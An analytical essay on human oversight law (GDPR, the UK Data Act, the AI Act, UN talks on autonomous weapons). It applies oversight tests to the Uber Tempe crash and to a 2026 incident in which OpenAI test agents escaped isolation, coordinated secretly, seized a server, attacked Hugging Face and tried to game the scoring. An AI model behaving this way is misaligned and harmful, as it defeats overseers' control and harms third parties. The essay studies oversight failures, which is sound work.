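The GDPR already applies to the benefits office. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that organisations draw on it when planning oversight under the AI Act. Article 22, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a benefit has such effects, so Article 22 covers a refusal if it is based solely on automated processing.

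The EU's data protection authorities explained the word "solely" in guidelines on automated decisions that they revised in 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

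This guidance covers more of the four conditions in a few sentences than Article 14 does in five paragraphs. It calls for a person with authority, which helps to identify the controlling subject and supports actual control. The phrase "all the relevant data" sets a strict transparency requirement, which a clerk whose screen leaves out the income figure cannot meet. The word "routinely" covers intention, because a clerk who has full power to change a decision but approves each draft out of habit does not count as involved.

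The office, as the controller under the GDPR, must be able to demonstrate compliance. The guidelines recommend that its data protection impact assessment record the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it occurs. A flow chart with a box marked "human review" would show the stage. Showing the degree requires more evidence, such as a log of how long clerks spend on each draft and a comparison of their corrections with the known errors. The SCHUFA ruling makes the stage harder to establish, because an earlier score can itself be the decision.

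A contract, explicit consent or a law can permit full automation, so Article 22 does not oblige anyone to put a human in control. An organisation that fully automates a decision must normally let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. If the office persuades a court that its clerk is meaningfully involved, Article 22 no longer applies and the claimant loses these safeguards, though probably not the ordinary right to appeal. An office can therefore gain by presenting a token review as a real one, which the guidelines try to prevent.

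### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the use of personal data to predict or evaluate something about a person. The involvement of a clerk who nearly always follows a predicted risk of fraud is therefore less likely to count as meaningful than that of a clerk who checks a sum. The Act also lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

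The definition puts into statute what the European authorities had put into guidance, but UK law restricts automated decisions less. In the EU, an organisation needs one of the exceptions before it can fully automate a significant decision. In the UK, it can usually do so without one if it informs the person and allows them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records, so a British office could automate a simple housing claim more easily than a disability claim.

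The label therefore matters less in the UK, although an organisation can still avoid the safeguards by showing that a human was meaningfully involved. In AI guidance that predates the Act, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says reviewers should take an active part, weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

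The ICO has also suggested checking this with a "mystery shopping" exercise, in which the organisation feeds the system misleading data so that the reviewer ought to disagree with the result. This is a test with seeded errors, and it produces much better evidence than a training certificate. But a reviewer can fail it because of poor information, lack of time or lack of will, so the organisation would still need the separate tests to find out which.

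### The UN draft on autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's draft, *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator in those tasks.

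According to the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of such weapons within international law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair had asked delegates whether this phrase allows people to exercise control indirectly, for example before the weapon selects a target. The measures in the draft suggest that it does. States should:

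- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the weapon from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

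The first measure concerns the controlling subject, and the others mostly concern actual control. The "and/or" is a weak point because a weapon that destroys itself after an hour would satisfy the last measure even if nobody could stop it during that hour. For transparency, the draft calls for testing in realistic conditions, training and understandable interfaces. States would review their own weapons and exchange their practices only voluntarily, so an outsider would have little way to check.

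Delegates changed this text considerably before adopting a report by consensus in early September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript, the chair explains that he replaced a requirement to understand the weapons with a requirement that people can understand them, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. The revised requirement applies to the weapon rather than the commander, so a weapon with a clear manual could meet it even if the commander had never read the manual.

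Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text further. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it omits design, development and ethical considerations. It keeps the statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch considers the result "significantly watered down" but sufficient for negotiations.

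The word order also changed. The December draft refers to "human judgement and control", but by September delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment". Read literally, the later phrase leaves open whether a human has to exercise the control.

A definition can also determine which weapons need control. In another unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair distinguishes between a specific group of targets that personnel have identified, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. Only a weapon that chooses its targets from a class clearly falls under the group's description. The description therefore covers a missile that searches an area for any tank, but might not cover one that a commander sends against a particular column of tanks.

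### For and against a binding rule

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that goes beyond existing humanitarian law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them.

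The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks, warships or missiles. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but a protected object by the afternoon, when it carries civilians again. A weapon instructed in the morning could still attack it. A tank's status is much less likely to change. The proposal would also allow the missile defences that, according to Wood, would be banned if human control were required over each attack.

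Other supporters stress legal certainty. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the report's adoption, Austria warns that many different national interpretations could undermine international law and argues that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing.

At the same meeting, Russia maintained that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It accepted that human control is important for compliance but wanted each state to choose its own methods. Russia also argued that such weapons can reduce the harm of war. If a weapon identifies a target more accurately than a frightened soldier would, a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Türkiye, which also opposes using the group's work as a basis for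 a treaty, stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control over a weapon.

Existing law partly supports the opponents. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, which is hard to do if nobody can recall the weapon. But not every state has joined that protocol, and Türkiye expressly reminded the meeting that it had not. Existing law also sets no limits on how long a weapon may search or over what area. If each state chooses its own methods of control, as Russia proposes, a state that cannot recall its weapons in flight could claim human control just as a state that can.

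The review conference in November 2026 did not settle the dispute. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before.

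The convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough. According to Human Rights Watch, the campaign Stop Killer Robots reported in September that 70 of the 128 parties, about 55%, favoured negotiating a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries at the conference supported binding rules and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Until states agree on an instrument, the September text remains a set of recommendations, so an assessor can use it to question a defence ministry but cannot accuse the ministry of breaking it.

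### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if people cannot provide that oversight. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and made two criticisms.

One criticism of policies that require human oversight is that they assume abilities most people lack. Research on automation bias and algorithmic advice suggests that people often accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. An experiment by the Joint Research Centre supports this criticism, since professionals who knew that their AI advice could discriminate followed it as often as those who had fair advice. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about Article 14 and claims that there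 is no evidence that such oversight works. That claim is too strong, because overseers do sometimes tell right outputs from wrong ones. But the results vary so much with the task and the interface that legislators cannot assume oversight will work.

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. A government agency can defend questionable software by pointing to the clerk who checks it. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the clerk rather than on the agency that bought the software or the company that built it, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. On this view, a weak oversight rule may be worse than none, because without the clerk the agency would have to defend the software itself.

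He proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm must first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives then review this justification, and the agency may use the algorithm only if they approve it.

One reply to Green is that overseers' abilities can be measured before anyone approves a system, with studies like those that Langer and colleagues describe. This would carry out half of Green's own remedy, since he also asks for evidence in advance. But overseers may do better in a test than they do at work. Suppose the software gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, and experienced staff working without it would get 300 wrong. When tested in a quiet room, clerks catch 60% of the software's errors, which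 leaves 200. If they change no correct drafts, they and the software do better than the staff alone, and the office gets its approval. At work the same clerks catch 8%, which leaves 460 errors, so the claimants would have been better off without the software.

A useful test before approval would therefore need to use the real workload and the real penalties for returning a draft, and to compare the results with those of staff who do not use the software. The approval should also lapse when the office changes the workload or the penalties. Small offices may not be able to afford such studies. Delay also harms claimants if they wait months while an agency gathers evidence for software that would have helped them.

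Testing answers Green's first criticism fairly well when someone can establish the right answer, but it does less to answer the second. Clerks may catch 95% of the cases in which software misapplies a rule, but if the rule itself is unjust, a good test result would make the arrangement look more respectable than it is. Only Green's second stage, which lets people outside the agency refuse the whole project, addresses that problem.

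### The rules compared

In the table, "indirectly" means that a rule addresses the intention to control only through something else, such as conduct or a stated purpose. The row on weapons combines the December 2025 draft with the chair's account of the September 2026 text.

| Rule, and who must comply | Controlling subject | Transparency | Actual control | Intention to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
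| AI Act, Article 13 (provider) | Not required | Required: instructions and output that the deployer can interpret | Not required, though the instructions must describe the oversight measures | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 14 (mainly the provider) | Partly: human beings, but no particular person | Required: overseers can understand and monitor the system | Required: overseers can override and stop it, with no time limit | Indirectly, through the stated aim of reducing risk |
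| AI Act, Article 26 (deployer) | Required: assigned overseers, who may not be the party in control | Partly, through competence and training | Partly, through authority, support and the duty to suspend use | Indirectly, through the duties to monitor and suspend |
| GDPR, Article 22 with the 2018 guidelines (controller) | Required if a decision is to count as human: someone with authority | Required on the same terms: all the relevant data | Required on the same terms: power to change the decision | Indirectly, because routine approval does not count |
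| UK rule of 2025 with the ICO's guidance (controller) | Required on similar terms | Required on similar terms | Required on similar terms | Indirectly, because reviewers must take an active part |
| UN texts on autonomous weapons (states, not binding) | A responsible chain of command | Effects that people can understand | Limits on the operation, and deactivation by a person or by the weapon itself | Indirectly, through accountability |

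## Two worked assessments: a self-driving car crash and a group of AI agents

An assessor can also apply the four tests after an accident, when investigators have already collected much of the evidence. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

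Each finding below has a confidence level, which is high if independent records support the finding, moderate if it depends on an inference or on one party's account, and low if the evidence conflicts.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself through Tempe at about the speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which had developed the driving system, was testing it with one employee, the operator, in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

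The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes to find their causes, without assigning blame. The sequence below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
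| 5.6 seconds | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and does not expect her to enter its lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 seconds | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside its path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
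| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out from her movement that she was walking into its lane.

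Uber's engineers had restricted emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. After that, it braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within set limits, and not just to make a collision less severe. If the car had braked at its limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at under 20 mph. This estimate ignores the time brakes take to build up force, and Uber had also limited how quickly that force could build.

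Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

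### What the operator could have done

The behaviour to assess is that the car kept driving towards a person in its path. The operator could stop this without asking anyone, since braking or steering immediately switched off the driving system. She was therefore a controlling subject for this behaviour.

To decide whether to brake, she needed to know that somebody was in the road, not how the software had classified that person. Investigators found that she had a clear view of the woman from at least 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so this shows what was visible, but not how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed it. The woman appears in the car's video only about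 two seconds before impact, but the investigators found that people at the site could see considerably more than the video suggests.

A short calculation gives the operator's time budget. Let v be the car's speed, a its braking deceleration, r the operator's reaction time and t the time left before impact at constant speed. The car has a distance of vt in which to stop. It travels vr before the brakes take effect and v²/(2a) afterwards, so it stops in time if:

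t ≥ r + v / (2a)

The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, and police estimated that it could brake at about 9 m/s², so the second term is 1.1 seconds. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the operator had to start reacting at least 2.6 seconds before impact. That left her about three seconds to notice the woman and realise that the car was not slowing down. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, she had about two seconds. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. When the operator looked up, it was too late to stop the car even if she had reacted instantly, and the alarm sounded after that.

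The operator's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the 39 minutes she spent on public roads. She looked down towards the console 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which operators report events. The tablet's data show that she was not using it then, and a video from before the drive shows her putting a phone in the console.

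About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signaled that it was disengaging, and she took over three seconds later. But besides responding to alerts, her job was to watch for dangers that the system missed, and she was not doing that.

The NTSB describes the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. She had completed this route 73 times. Complacency might explain a wandering mind as a lack of self-control, but by streaming a television show during the test drive, she also chose not to watch the road. She therefore failed the test of intention.

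### What Uber could have done

Uber could change the cars' software, their speed, the number of people in each one and whether the cars drove on public roads. It showed that it could take them off the roads by suspending all its road tests the day after the crash. Uber could not have braked this car, but it had months to make such a crash less likely.

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees, one ready to take over and the other recording anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, explaining that a new tablet made the recording easier and that the change would let it use more test cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the work, but found that removing the second person put more demands on the first and eliminated a safeguard.

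Uber could also check whether operators were watching the road, because a camera in each car filmed them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used the videos to identify 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, then dismissed nine and retrained the others. But it rarely watched the footage unless somebody had reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked this operator's videos.

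Supervisors could have checked operators more often. The Tempe centre employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so watching ten minutes of video per operator each week would have taken about 42 hours in total, or 2.6 hours per supervisor. A supervisor would probably have noticed an operator who looked down for a third of the time.

People at Uber also knew about the software's limits. The company trained its operators to watch for people crossing the road away from crossings, and operators said they routinely encountered them. Yet the software was not designed to predict this behaviour.

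The phone ban and the dismissals show that Uber wanted attentive operators. But it had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. After the crash, it put a second employee back in each car, which needed no new engineering, unlike some of its other changes. It installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It also enabled emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash and limited tests to 25 mph.

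| Condition | Operator | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling subject | Met, for stopping the car that night (high confidence) | Met, for the software, staffing and supervision (high) |
| Transparency | Met: a clear view of the road (high) | Met: videos of its operators and knowledge of the software's limits (moderate) |
| Actual control | Met until about 3 seconds before impact (moderate, since reaction times vary) | Met: it could restore the second operator or stop the tests (high) |
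| Intention to control | Not met (high) | Not met: it had rules but rarely checked them (moderate) |

### Who answered for the crash

Uber and the operator faced very different legal consequences. In March 2019 the Yavapai County prosecutor, who had taken over the case, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Uber had already reached a private settlement with members of the victim's family. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

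The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of such tests, and the decision of the pedestrian, who had drugs in her blood, to cross where she did.

The operator only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. She was the nearest human to a system that others had designed, and she alone faced criminal charges. But unlike a clerk who is allowed to return only 20 drafts a day, she probably could have prevented the harm. Finding that she failed does not excuse Uber, which chose to rely on one person's attention and then hardly checked whether she was paying attention.

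### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately in an isolated environment, but many found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes its own response in a technical report:

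| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and finds forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After an internal server fails, responders discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. They take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
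| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and blocks the test |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

### Who controlled the agents

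OpenAI launched the agents and could stop them without anyone's permission, so it was the controlling subject for their behaviour. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its own systems on 13 July, but it could not stop them from working elsewhere.

It is harder to say who at OpenAI was in charge. On-call staff gave the advice on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the importance of the agents' messages in early July. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must take part when a model misbehaves and who may decide to pause its work. This suggests, but does not prove, that these responsibilities were unclear before.

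The agents also directed each other. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that distributed work to hundreds of others and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to coordinate, though some of these efforts broke down in conflict. Chin and colleagues hold that a sufficiently goal-directed AI system can be in control. If so, the leading agents may have controlled parts of the attack, but that would not put any human in control of it.

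### What OpenAI could see

During the attack, the relevant knowledge was split between two companies. Hugging Face knew that somebody was attacking it but not who. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events without learning which model was behind them. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had the agents but did not know about the attack, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when they compared the stolen login details each had found.

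Yet OpenAI already had the evidence in its own systems, because many agents had written openly in their chains of thought about cheating on the test. OpenAI had monitored such reasoning mainly when its staff used models for coding, and much less in research tests.

The message board held over 70,000 messages and files, and many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), so nobody could have read all of it in time. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, but they still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes missed for a while. OpenAI therefore failed the test of transparency during the attack, even though it held the relevant records.

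The assessment is less clear for the weeks before the attack. By 27 June, responders knew that agents in the test were using an internal service as a message board and a route through the network. By 5 July, they also knew that agents had seized a server. These facts would have justified a longer halt, but the people who could order one did not learn all of them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as finding that the company missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs. Missing a sign is a failure of transparency, while failing to act on a sign that somebody has understood points to a lack of authority or intention. On OpenAI's account, both seem to have happened, at different levels of the company.

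### When OpenAI could have intervened

The attack came two weeks after the alert of 27 June. Even after the agents regained internet access on 8 July, more than 76 hours passed before they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. The alert that finally led OpenAI to discover the attack came more than eight days later.

Stopping the test run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack, since it grew out of later runs that began on 7 July. Keeping the tests suspended after 5 July would have prevented it. OpenAI could have done this, because it decided when the tests resumed.

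Its attempt to contain the agents without stopping the tests was less successful. On 5 and 6 July, it replaced the compromised server and closed the routes it knew about. Agents were on the internet again less than 48 hours after the new server started.

A complete shutdown also took time. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, within about a day of the alert. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the main model and closely related models, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. So a faster warning during the attack could have limited the damage but might not have prevented all of it.

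OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under its new procedures, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the staff cannot rule out danger within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. With one day's warning, this would leave 23 hours to stop the agents. That would be enough if the stop command worked within minutes, but not if some copies kept running for days.

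### What the rules and pauses show about intention

OpenAI clearly had some intention to control its agents before the attack. It isolated them, installed security monitoring and had staff on call. After finding the compromised server, it acted within a day and reported the weakness to the software's developer.

But its staff let the test run continue on 27 June, and the company resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had seized a server. If the staff thought the activity was harmless, they made an error of judgement. If they recognised the danger but did not want to interrupt the test, they lacked the intention to control the agents. OpenAI is now developing rules that state which kinds of misbehaviour require escalation. If such a rule had existed before June, the assessor could have compared the decision with it.

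The later pauses are stronger evidence. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Such pauses set a company back while its competitors keep working.

In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It then announced that it was pausing all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. Press Trust of India, relaying OpenAI's report, dates the agent's escape to 20 September. The Associated Press instead connects the pause with incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

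The September pause is better evidence of a settled purpose than the blocking of ExploitGym in July, because OpenAI already knew in July that its agents had probably attacked another company. The pause also counts against OpenAI on actual control, because an agent had again escaped its restrictions two months after the attack. Neither response proves that OpenAI would now stop a test after a warning as ambiguous as the one on 27 June.

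| Condition | Before the attack, 27 June to 10 July | From the attack to the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling subject | Met by OpenAI (high confidence), though the responsible post is unclear (moderate) | The same |
| Transparency | Partly met: responders saw warnings that leaders did not understand (moderate) | Not met: OpenAI did not know about the attack (high) |
| Actual control | Met for stopping the tests, but not for containing the agents while they ran (moderate) | Partly met: with a warning, it could have cut the attack short (moderate) |
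| Intention to control | Partly met (low) | Not tested, since OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop |

### Where the accounts disagree

The investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Early coverage by Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI also says they were trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. Many already believed that their tasks were impossible, and they had found a way to generate the required answer. But they expected the scorer to reject it because they had not obtained it in the intended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had not set up a check on how answers were obtained.

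This matters for preventing another attack. If agents want the answers, OpenAI can protect the places where answers are stored. That would not discourage agents that already have an answer and want to know how to get credit for it. Removing impossible tasks from the test would help more in that case.

OpenAI also attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but its own figures suggest that these elements were common. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The combination may have been new, but OpenAI had seen signs of it before the attack.

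The evidence from Tempe is more independent. The NTSB is a government agency that had access to the car, the site and the phone records. Wijk and colleagues kept to questions and dates agreed with OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They accepted the computing credits but no payment. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and they acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The findings about 27 June and 5 July therefore depend on OpenAI's account, which is fairly credible on these points because they reflect badly on the company.

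Even an independent investigation can revise its findings. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises the NTSB's early account of the Tempe crash, in which the car detected the woman about 6 seconds before impact and classified the situation as an emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. These figures are close to the final ones, but the early account also repeated Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. The final report describes a more complicated design that delayed hard braking and then allowed it only if braking could prevent the crash. An assessor using the early account would have reached the same finding about the operator but misunderstood what Uber's engineers had to fix.

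### Which condition failed first

In the Tempe crash, Uber failed the test of intention to control before the operator did. By the time she started her shift, the company had gone about five months without a second person in the car and had rarely checked whether the remaining operator was watching. Her lack of intention to control the car was the last failure before the crash.

At OpenAI, transparency probably failed first. A team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the messages meant. If these leaders received the information in May and chose to do nothing, then the intention to control failed first instead.

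Both companies recorded the evidence they needed but hardly looked at it. Uber could have fixed this by giving its supervisors a few more hours a week. OpenAI had far too much material for people to read, so it needed other AI systems to select what mattered. It would have had to test those systems too.

Staffing may also have contributed at OpenAI. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the attack began on a Saturday. An assessor should ask how many people were on duty on those days and whether any of them had the authority to stop a test.

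### How hindsight distorts the tests

Anyone who watches the recordings knowing that a woman is about to cross the road will spot her. The operator did not know on which trip this would happen, and Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. That does not excuse the operator's watching television, but the three seconds she had would have felt shorter than they seem in hindsight. A fairer test would put operators in a simulator for several uneventful hours before a pedestrian appears.

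In Uber's simulation of the crash, its new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But engineers had changed the software after studying this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a different unusual situation. Uber also reported that allowing earlier emergency braking had not caused more false alarms, but it was now testing at 25 mph instead of 45.

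The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its present monitoring would have caught the agents. Its researchers knew what they were looking for when they reviewed the old transcripts. If a monitor watches 20,000 agents on a day when none of them does anything dangerous, and flags 1% of them, it raises 200 false alarms. At 30 minutes each, staff would need 100 hours to rule them out. Under such pressure, they may start dismissing alarms too quickly and miss a real one.

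Whether the alert of 27 June should have stood out depends on how many harmless alerts the responders were handling at the time. An assessor could test this by mixing the information the responders had that day with other alerts from the same weeks and showing the set to security staff who have not heard of the incident. If most of them would have stopped the run, OpenAI's decision looks wrong even without hindsight. If few would have, the company needed clearer rules more than different people.

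Some of the evidence was available to the companies beforehand. Uber knew before the crash that 18 operators had broken its phone ban, and OpenAI knew before it resumed testing that agents had taken control of one of its servers. Neither company could have predicted exactly what would happen next, but both had reason to check more closely before continuing.
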